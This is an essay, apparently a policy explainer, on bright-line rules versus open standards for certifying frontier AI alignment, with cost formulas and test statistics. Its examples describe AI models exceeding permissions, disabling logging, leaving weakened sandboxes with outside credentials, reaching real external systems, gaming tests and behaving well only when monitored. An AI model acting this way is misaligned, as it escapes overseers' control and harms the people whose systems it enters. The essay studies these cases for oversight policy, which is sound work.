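# Vague adequacy standards and the discretion they give AI certifiers

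## What it means to certify that an AI system is aligned well enough

An AI system is aligned to the degree that it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. A coding assistant is misaligned if it deletes a failing test to make the program appear to work instead of fixing the bug as its user asked, or if it fixes bugs honestly only while a monitor is running. Developers cannot measure alignment directly. They infer it from how a model behaves in tests and in use, which gives them evidence that can be stronger or weaker. Anyone who makes a permission depend on alignment therefore has to decide how much alignment is enough.

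The permissions in question concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave regulators an early definition of them as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such a model might let a non-expert design a biological weapon, or evade human control. The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. The paper suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first way to pick out candidates, and later bills have often used a computation threshold. It also conceded that its definition was too imprecise for an actual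 regulation.

Anderljung and colleagues also considered licensing, under which a developer would need a government's permission to deploy such a model and potentially even to develop it. In the version discussed here, permission depends on alignment, so somebody has to examine and accept the evidence of alignment before a developer may release a model or scale (train a stronger one, usually with more computing power). Scaling is the harder case because the stronger model does not exist yet and the evidence has to come from its predecessors, whereas people can test a model that is awaiting release.

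Leading developers now endorse something close to this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles, one of which would require developers to demonstrate that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before they go beyond each successive threshold of capability. This demand could delay a developer for years or for an afternoon, depending on who judges what is sufficient, so Downes is too quick to dismiss the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

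*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each laboratory would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The important limitation for certification is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer could therefore know precisely when it has to stop and present its evidence without having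 a numerical standard for how good that evidence must be.

The certifier is whoever has the authority to declare that a model meets the test for scaling or release. That could be a government agency, a government-licensed private auditor, a court, or the developer itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and drafts now circulating in the US Congress, which contain several of these arrangements.

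The United States already has something like certification, but no statute for it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a de facto licensing regime and objects that the government used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire external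 auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### One request under two wordings

Suppose a developer has tested its current model and asks for permission to train a stronger one. The law that governs the request could take either of these forms:

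- Wording A: the current model must take no more than 1 unauthorized action in 1,000 prescribed test scenarios.
- Wording B: the current model must be adequately aligned.

The developer runs the 1,000 scenarios, and the logs show three incidents. In one scenario, the model opened a file outside the folder it had permission to use. In another, it sent an email without waiting for approval. In the third, it switched off a logging tool that was slowing its work down.

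Under wording A the request fails, because three is more than one. The developer can still contest the result, but what it can contest is almost entirely a matter of fact. Perhaps the logging tool crashed and the model had nothing to do with it. Perhaps a user had approved the email an hour earlier. If two of the three incidents fall away, the developer gets its permission. Whoever hears the dispute needs the logs and probably an engineer, and does not need any view about how well aligned an AI system ought to be, since the legislature formed that view beforehand and wrote it down as a number. (The word "unauthorized" leaves a little room for argument. Does permission to tidy a folder cover deleting things from it? A careful drafter would close most of that room with a definition.)

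A model that passes under wording A may still be unsafe. Even the number of unauthorized actions counted in the test depends partly on luck. If the chance of an unauthorized action is the same in every scenario and the scenarios are independent, a model with a true rate of 3 in 1,000 will still pass about one time in five, and a model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will fail about one time in four. A certifier could therefore approve the worse model and reject the better one while applying the law correctly.

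Under wording B, even if the developer and the certifier agree about all three incidents, one certifier could approve the request and another refuse it without either breaking the law. The first might approve it because the previous model had nine incidents in the same scenarios, the three new ones did no damage, and no competitor does better. The second might refuse it because a model that switches off logging has removed the means by which people would catch it doing anything else, so even one such case is too many. Running the scenarios again would not settle their disagreement, which is about what "adequately" requires, whether improvement on an earlier model counts, and how much weight to give a single bad incident.

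Under wording B, the parties can still dispute the facts about the email and the logging tool, and once those are settled, they can also dispute what the law requires. Lawyers would call wording A a rule and wording B a standard.

Real evidence is also likely to be much less clear than three log entries. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently had extensive access inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain how to interpret it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was assessing the pace of research rather than certifying alignment,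 but a certifier with similar access would probably face similar evidence. Under wording B, it would have to interpret the evidence and the word "adequately" together, and outsiders checking its reasoning might see only a fraction of that evidence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A real condition of the wording B type has drawn tens of thousands of signatures. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, released a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry among the signatories. Under the statement, which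 Hardin (2026) reproduces in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the prohibition would be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

If that sentence were a legal test, someone would have to interpret nearly every word. A "broad" consensus might mean two thirds of AI researchers or all but a handful of them, and somebody would have to decide whether researchers employed by AI companies count. "Safely" has no defined level of risk. "Buy-in" is looser than "support", so one official might accept an opinion poll while another might insist on a referendum. The sentence also doesn't specify who would announce that the consensus had been reached.

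The institute's announcement gives more than one version of the condition for ending the ban. Under Hardin's opening summary, the ban lasts until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable", but under the signed sentence, its end depends on what scientists believe. One condition could be met without the other, since scientists could agree that the technology is safe and be wrong, or a safe design could exist while they were still arguing about it.

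Supporters and critics interpret the statement's conditions differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described the proposal as simply one "to require adequate safety measures", which replaces one undefined phrase with another. The blogger thezvi, who also signed, doubts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low but nonzero risk. A commenter on that post asked whether any technology since fire had met both conditions, and saw the statement as an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. A lenient official could therefore lift the ban decades before a strict one applying the same sentence, and the strict one might never lift it.

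Vagueness is a weak objection to a petition, as this one's defenders have explained. According to thezvi, the writer Scott Alexander argued that people can usefully declare a shared aim first and work out specific plans later. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, recalled that campaigners demanded a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor". The comparison works for the campaign stage, but the legislatures that later restricted child labor wrote ages into their statutes. Otherwise, an inspector or judge would have had to choose the age.

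In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called both the ban and the concept of superintelligence nebulous. He predicted that any statutory definition would also cover systems that people want. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. As with a new medicine, the company would have to satisfy independent experts with no money at stake that its system was "safe enough", and it could supply whatever definitions and measurements it liked. This answers Ball's complaint about the word "superintelligence", but "safe enough" is also undefined, so the experts would have to decide how safe is enough.

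Ball next argued that an aviation regulator asks a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, for example that the chemistry of a turbine conforms to a particular technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark countered that the government wants to know the high-level result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and that companies can reach it however they like. Both approaches are closer to wording A than to wording B, since an engineer can check an alloy against a specification or a failure rate against a figure. Ball doubted that anyone could say what the equivalent statements would be for a system as general as a frontier model. If he is right, legislators may write "adequately aligned" because they do not yet know which number to put in its place, rather than out of carelessness.

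The developer in the example still needs a yes-or-no answer, so under wording B someone has to set the amount that the legislature left out. Who decides what the undefined words mean, and what are the consequences of giving that person the choice?

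## Bright-line rules and open standards

Lawyers have long debated the choice between bright-line rules and open standards. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, finds the main arguments already in the work of Rudolph von Ihering, a nineteenth-century German jurist. A bright-line rule requires an official to respond in a fixed way whenever certain easily recognized facts are present. Ihering's model was a law under which age alone determines whether a person has legal capacity, for example to make a binding contract. An open standard refers directly to one of the law's purposes. Kennedy's examples include good faith, due care, fairness and reasonableness. A judge who applies a standard has to find the facts and then assess them in light of its purpose. "Adequately aligned" is a very open standard in this sense, because it only restates the purpose of certification,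 which is to have adequately aligned models.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) looks instead at what officials do when a law gives a bad result in a particular case. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a generalization about age and responsible driving that is wrong about some people. If an examiner may license a careful fifteen-year-old because the law is meant to ensure responsible drivers, the age limit is only a rule of thumb. It is a rule to the extent that the examiner has to turn the fifteen-year-old away anyway, and Schauer calls such a generalization "entrenched". On this account, a certifier that approved a model with three incidents because it judged all three harmless would turn wording A into something close to a standard, even though the text stayed the same.

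Bright-line rules and open standards differ in degree. In Schauer's example, a police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour only has to find out how fast the car was going. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" also has to decide what safe driving is. Schauer pointed out in a lecture at the International Criminal Court that constitutions differ in the same way. The American constitution guarantees "due process of law", while South Africa's requires that a suspect hear the charges in open court within 48 hours and provides for the deadline falling on a day when the courts are closed.

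*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is determined. Lawmakers determine most of a rule's content before people act, while adjudicators determine most of a standard's content afterwards. Licensing complicates this distinction a little. If a certifier decides what "adequately aligned" means when a developer requests release, the decision comes before the public is exposed to the model but after the developer has paid to train it. The developer therefore bears most of the uncertainty about what the standard requires.

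Kaplow's version is probably the most useful of the three for certification, because it replaces an argument about words with a factual question about when somebody decided how much alignment was enough.

### Complexity and strictness

The choice between rules and standards is different from the choice between simple and complex law, though people often confuse the two. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates the difference with a lawmaker who wants commercial pilots to retire when the accident risk they pose outweighs the cost of finding and training replacements. The lawmaker could write that down in several ways, each of which belongs in one cell of this table.

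| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday | Nobody may fly whose age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements match a disqualifying combination in a set of tables |
| Standard | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk, considering age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience |

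The age limit grounds many safe pilots mostly because it uses a single fact. People usually give such errors as a reason to dislike rules, but the tables would also be a rule and would ground fewer safe pilots. Kaplow insisted on this point, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry, treats the precision of the law and the choice between rules and standards as separate topics. Comparing a one-line rule with a judge who considers everything confuses the two.

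The bottom right cell matters more for AI bills. Although a list of factors looks precise, Diver observes that it adds relatively little clarity if the lawmaker does not define the factors or say how much weight each one gets. A statute that only required the certifier to consider deception, resistance to shutdown, unauthorized actions and ten other factors would still be an open standard, because two certifiers who considered all of them could disagree about whether the model was adequately aligned.

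How strict a requirement is doesn't depend on how clear it is. A law that allowed 900 unauthorized actions in 1,000 scenarios would be a clear rule that nearly any model would pass. If a certifier interpreted the open standard "adequately aligned" as "has never misled a tester", possibly no frontier model would pass. A developer that expects a hostile certifier might therefore lobby for a numerical limit, while a safety campaigner who expects the legislature to set a weak limit might prefer an open standard. Both would understand their own interests, though they might describe the dispute as one about clarity.

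### Counting the costs

Diver proposed choosing the wording with the greatest net benefit to society, and sorted the consequences under four headings: how well people comply, how often the law produces the wrong result, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. He based these loosely on the categories in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974). Kaplow concentrates on the last two and considers how often people will use the law. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to do the research and win agreement on the answer in advance, while a standard costs more to use, because the parties have to work out the answer each time.

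Let *R* be the cost of drafting the rule and *r* the cost of each application, and let *S* and *s* be the same costs for the standard. Over *n* applications, the rule is cheaper when

*R* + *n* × *r* < *S* + *n* × *s*

which, if the rule is cheaper to apply, is the same as saying that *n* is greater than (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that turning "adequately aligned" into a defensible numerical threshold takes two years of research, trial evaluations and hearings, and costs $60 million, while enacting the phrase alone costs $2 million. Checking a model against the threshold costs $500,000, and arguing about the phrase, with experts and lawyers on each side, costs $3.5 million. The threshold costs $58 million more to create but saves $3 million per application, so it is cheaper overall from the twentieth application onward.

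About five companies develop frontier models. If each makes two requests a year, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard during its second year, provided the number is still useful by then. If new training methods make the 1,000 scenarios worthless after twelve months, the rule has cost $65 million to decide ten requests that the standard would have decided for $37 million, and the drafters have to start again. If the number stays useful for three years, the rule costs $75 million and the standard $107 million. The relevant *n* is how many times people use the rule before it goes out of date, which is low because there are few developers and the technology changes quickly.

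There are two reasons not to choose the standard on that basis alone. The first is that *n* is larger than the number of formal requests. Kaplow counts each time people consult the law to decide what to do, as well as each time an adjudicator applies it, and a developer's staff might consult an alignment test every week while they train a model. Each time, they would have to guess what an open standard requires or pay for advice.

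The formula also omits the cost of wrong decisions, which for a frontier model could be much larger than the drafting and legal costs combined. Suppose that a wrong approval does $10 billion of damage and that certifiers applying the standard wrongly approve one in every 100 requests. The expected damage is then $100 million per request, or $1 billion over the ten requests. If the research behind the rule cuts the error rate to one in 200, the rule saves $500 million and its drafting cost hardly matters. If the number in the rule turns out to be a poor measure and the error rate rises to one in 50, the rule costs society an extra $1 billion.

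High stakes favor a rule only if research done in advance leads to better decisions than judgment exercised later. But they justify spending far more on that research than the small number of developers alone would justify. Diver would expect high stakes to push lawmakers toward flexible or intricate tests. His example is the US Supreme Court, which objected to excessively rigid death penalty statutes because it considered a mistaken execution so grave. He also argues that tests for granting licenses tend to be vaguer than prohibitions because a licensing official has to predict how something large and complicated will behave, and simple tests are especially likely to produce bad predictions.

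Diver also gives a less flattering explanation for vague law. Getting a group to agree on a number is harder the larger the group is and the more its members' values differ, so legislatures and multi-member agencies will tend to choose phrases like "unreasonable risk". The drafting cost *R* in the formula includes the political difficulty of reaching agreement, which legislators bear themselves, whereas developers and the certifier bear most of the cost of applying the law. A legislature could therefore choose the standard even where the rule would cost everyone else less.

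### How bright-line rules go wrong

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Kennedy notes that nearly all rules do both. If the law denies legal capacity to everyone under 21 because immature people lack free will, it restricts some people who are mature at nineteen and leaves alone others who are still immature at forty. An official who applies the rule must treat people arbitrarily. In Kennedy's account, lawmakers accept this when they expect worse arbitrariness from letting officials decide case by case who has free will.

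The Delaney clause in American food and drug law is a famous example of an over-inclusive rule. Congress enacted it for food additives in 1958 and for color additives in 1960. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and makes no exception for small risks. In 1986 the FDA nonetheless approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. If all 240 million or so Americans of the time had faced those risks, the expected number of cancer cases would have been about 27 from the red dye and about one hundredth of a case from the orange one.

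The FDA argued that Congress could not have meant to prohibit risks this small. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court agreed with the agency that the risks were trivial. The court noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. By that measure, the red dye was about as dangerous as a peanut every six years. But the court ruled against the FDA because the clause had no exception for trivial risks and the court would not add one. In Schauer's terms, the FDA wanted to decide the case by the purpose behind the generalization, but the court kept the generalization entrenched.

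The clause still has this effect. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of another dye, Red No. 3, for use in food and swallowed medicines because it had caused cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism responsible does not occur in humans.

The clause is defensible. It spared the FDA from deciding how many cases of cancer to accept in exchange for a better cosmetic dye, and it denied manufacturers the chance to lobby over that decision. Losing a few dyes also does little harm. The same approach would do much more harm if applied to frontier models. A law against releasing any model that had ever deceived its testers would be easy to apply, but it would probably keep every current frontier model off the market, including ones now used for medical research.

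The best-known rule in AI policy, the computation threshold that many bills use to identify frontier models, has failed in the opposite direction. The threshold is commonly 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order on AI used it in October 2023, as did SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, defined a frontier model as a broadly trained general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations. Unlike an adequacy test, the threshold determines which models the law covers, so a model below it never has to go before the certifier.

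In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. A law that used only this threshold to identify the most capable models would therefore have missed some of them.

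*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, anticipated this problem. It explains that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that better algorithms could let developers build highly capable models below a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes a related problem. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90 to 99% of the computation and was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers now get much of their progress from other methods, such as training a model on data generated by another model, and regulations often don't count the computation these methods use. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but doesn't mention the computation used to generate training data.

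A fixed line also becomes over-inclusive as computation gets cheaper and more unremarkable models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's lower line of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators will have to raise such thresholds or cope with a large number of models. Raising the line would make it more under-inclusive, because more of the efficient and capable models would fall below it.

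The drafters of the FRONTIER Act seem to have planned only for a threshold that becomes too low. Their July text let the regulator raise the threshold, but no provision in the same section let it lower one. Yet the section also directed the regulator to set the threshold where it would best cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. *Rules and Reversibility* argues that the more precisely a lawmaker states a rule, the less room judges have to adjust it when conditions change, so a court could do little to help.

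This is an argument against relying on a compute threshold alone, which its more careful supporters never proposed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and updating the threshold as the technology changes. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below its threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This discretion lets the Commission cover models that the threshold would miss, so the EU combines a bright-line rule with an open standard.

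### Why rules and standards drift together

Frederick Schauer thought combinations like the EU's were to be expected. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), he argued that officials applying rules tend to add exceptions until the rules resemble standards, while officials applying standards tend to add tests and presumptions until the standards resemble rules. If he is right, the legislature's choice of wording matters less in the long run than either side of a drafting dispute believes.

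Bright-line rules create pressure for exceptions. In Schauer's example, a restaurant with a "no dogs allowed" sign will generally let in a well-behaved guide dog. Diver imagines similar pressure to exempt especially robust pilots from a rule that they must retire at 60. The lawmaker then has to define "robust." "Reasonably healthy" brings back the vagueness that the rule was supposed to remove, and a requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes has little to do with flying. An early version of California's SB 1047 added a similarly vague clause to a bright-line rule. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the final version dropped this clause and added a minimum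 training cost of $100 million, which made the definition clearer but less able to cover cheap, capable models.

Courts can turn a standard into a rule and back again without any change in legislation, as two American railroad cases show. A driver approaching a crossing has to take reasonable care, and for a long time juries decided what that meant. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), after a train had killed a driver whose view of the track was blocked, Justice Holmes tried to settle the matter permanently with a rule. A driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was coming had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Cardozo observed that a train can easily arrive while the driver is walking back to the vehicle, and that getting out may be useless or even dangerous. The Court went back to asking what was reasonable in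 the circumstances.

Convergence is only a tendency, and courts can resist it. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, judges stopped an agency from adding a sensible exception to a rule. There is also reason to doubt that "adequately aligned" would become predictable over time. Courts developed negligence law by deciding an enormous number of similar accident cases and publishing their reasons. Kennedy describes how case law gradually fills in a standard with narrow rules, but notes that these can be so closely tied to particular facts that they have little or no value as precedents. A certifier of frontier models would decide perhaps ten requests a year. Each would concern a new model with new capabilities, and much of the evidence would be confidential. The developer in the example would learn very little from the decision on last year's model about how the certifier would judge its own three incidents.

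### What an open standard can do

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks words like "reasonable" guide people's conduct by requiring them to think. He therefore considers it a mistake to treat an open standard as an unfinished rule, as most of the argument so far has done. *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) discusses a traffic law that forbids driving faster than is reasonable and proper. To obey it, a driver has to pay attention to the fog, the width of the road and the children on the sidewalk, and adjust. A limit of 55 miles per hour also guides conduct, but it gives a driver no reason to slow down to 40 when the fog comes in.

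This applies fairly well to alignment. Under wording A, a developer knows its model will face 1,000 prescribed scenarios, so it can train the model to behave well in those and neglect everything else. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under wording B, staff who discovered a dangerous tendency that no scenario covered would have a legal reason to fix it, because the certifier might count it against the developer. Nobody yet has a complete list of the ways a frontier model can be misaligned, so a law that makes developers look for new ones has some value.

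Montana tried Waldron's kind of traffic law. From December 1995 the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. In 1996 an officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving 85 miles per hour on a dry, clear day. The officer considered that speed unreasonable for the road, but Stanko disagreed. The Montana Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 1998, holding that the law was too vague to tell drivers what it prohibited, and the legislature adopted a limit of 75 the following year. Drivers could probably use the standard to decide when to slow down, but it was much less useful to the officer and the court, who had to decide whether Stanko had slowed down enough.

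A certifier is more like the officer who enforces a traffic rule than the driver who follows it. Diver observes that licensing rules are addressed more to the officials who grant licenses than to applicants. Waldron's defense of vague standards works for a developer that wants to know what to worry about while it trains a model. The same standard also shows a certifier what to consider, including the switched-off logging tool and the email sent without approval. But the certifier must still decide whether to certify, and "adequately" does not specify how many such incidents are too many.

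## What "adequately aligned" leaves open, and how that becomes power

Before a certifier can decide whether a model is adequately aligned, it has to answer at least seven questions that the phrase leaves open:

- Which harms count? A certifier could count every unauthorized action, including the unapproved email in the earlier example, or only actions that might lead to deaths.
- How much risk is acceptable, and does the limit apply per task, per year or over the model's whole period of use?
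- What is the comparison? It could be the developer's previous model, the best competing model, a human doing the same work, or a world in which nobody releases the new model.
- How confident must the certifier be that the risk is within the limit?
- What evidence is admissible? Besides test results, there are records from actual use, studies of the model's internal workings and the developer's own arguments.
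- Do the model's benefits, and the cost of delaying it, count in its favor?
- Who bears the burden of proof? When the evidence is inconclusive, somebody has to lose.

If each question had only two defensible answers, the possible combinations would make 128 different tests. Most of these tests would give the same result for an obviously dangerous or harmless model. Their results are more likely to differ for a frontier model, which often improves on its predecessors in some respects and gets worse in others.

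Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is typical. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Its overall score for misaligned behavior was slightly worse than that of Opus 5 and better than that of Mythos 5. A certifier could therefore see a small step backward or an improvement, depending on which of the two models they used for comparison. They would also have to decide whether cooperating with misuse counts as misalignment, since the model is doing what its user intends but not what its developer intends.

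"Adequately aligned" also leaves open whether a certifier may weigh a model's benefits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits Claude Mythos 5.2 with solving two open problems in black hole physics. In Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Mozilla engineer says the model roughly doubled the previous version's results in searches for security flaws in Firefox. A certifier allowed to weigh benefits could approve a model because it helps fix such flaws, while one limited to alignment could not approve it for that reason and might add that an attacker could use the same skill.

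### Zero failures in 300 tests

Suppose the developer from the earlier example fixes its model and runs 300 new scenarios, and the model takes no unauthorized actions at all. If the scenarios are independent and the model has the same chance *p* of failing in each one, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^300

For a failure rate of 1%, this comes to about 4.9%. A model with that failure rate would rarely produce such a clean record, so the certifier can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* clean tests give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The developer would need about 3,000 clean tests to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million.

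Whether the 300 clean tests are enough depends on how much risk is acceptable and how confident the certifier has to be:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | At 90% confidence | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 100 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1 in 1,000 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A statute that required only adequate alignment would be compatible with every cell of this table, and the developer could test for another month and still not know which cell it was in.

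The burden of proof can matter as much as either number, because the same test record can be too weak for either side to prove its case. The model discussed earlier had three incidents in 1,000 scenarios. Suppose the law limits its true failure rate, rather than the number of incidents in the test, to 1 in 1,000. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the model is within the limit, it falls far short, because the record is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 130. If the certifier has to show with 95% confidence that the model exceeds the limit, it also fails, because a model exactly at the limit would have three or more incidents about 8% of the time, and that chance would have to be 5% or less.

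These calculations also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they assume that the tests are independent. If the 300 scenarios were ten slight variations on each of 30 situations, and the model always behaved the same way across the variations of a given situation, the developer would have only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound would be about 9.5% instead of 1%. There is no standard way to count how many independent situations a set of alignment tests contains, so the certifier would have to judge that too.

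### Whether 3.1% is adequate

One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic tested how models behaved in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems). Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes settings as low.

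No certifier had to approve that rating. If one had needed to decide whether the model was adequately aligned, it could have judged the 3.1% rate against several benchmarks. The rate is about one-thirteenth of Mythos 5's, a huge improvement in roughly five months. It is practically the same as Opus 5.5's, since chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.2 percentage points even with 1,000 scenarios for each model. It is also 31 times the limit in wording A, and an employer would probably dismiss someone who used other people's passwords at one of every 32 opportunities.

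The 3.1% figure is also not the rate at which the model would misbehave in ordinary work, because most tasks don't offer it a weak sandbox. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 did, that the model behaved there as it did in the test, and that users gave it a million tasks a day. It would then take about three such actions a day, while a model like Mythos 5 would take 39. Whether three is tolerable depends on what the model finds outside the sandbox. Three a day would be a nuisance if it usually found a spare configuration file, but alarming if it sometimes found the password to a hospital's records.

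Anthropic's risk ratings got worse while its sandbox results improved. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low", after correcting a summary in the same document that had called it "low". In September the company rated Mythos 5.1 "low", a worse rating, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept that rating later the same month. Mythos 5, which left its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, therefore had a better rating than the model that did so in 3.1%.

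The rating and the sandbox test can reasonably differ, because the rating covers the chance of catastrophic harm after all the company's precautions, while the test measures one kind of misbehavior. The June rating may also predate the test. Anthropic said it changed the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain, so the rating got worse because the company trusted its own methods less, which need not mean the model was worse. But a certifier who cared mainly about observed behavior could have ranked the two models the other way round without misusing the word "adequate".

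The incident rate also depends on which records are counted. Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems four times during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents after scanning about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000 records. After finding the fourth among records that this scan had missed, the company widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, a rate of one per 120 million. The larger set includes an enormous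 number of records in which the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. A developer would understandably prefer to quote the lower rate, and the phrase "adequately aligned" gives a certifier no reason to insist on the higher one.

The company's argument for its rating also relies partly on probabilities expressed in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance. Both could agree with the report's claims, even though the second reader's estimate of the risk is more than 20 times the first's.

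In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is still low, but describes Anthropic's assessments of whether a new model has entered a higher risk category as "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and somebody decides whether they have gone up too far, which usually leads to good decisions. Both observations are plausible, and together they describe expert discretion fairly well.

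### Why alignment resists a number more than reactor safety does

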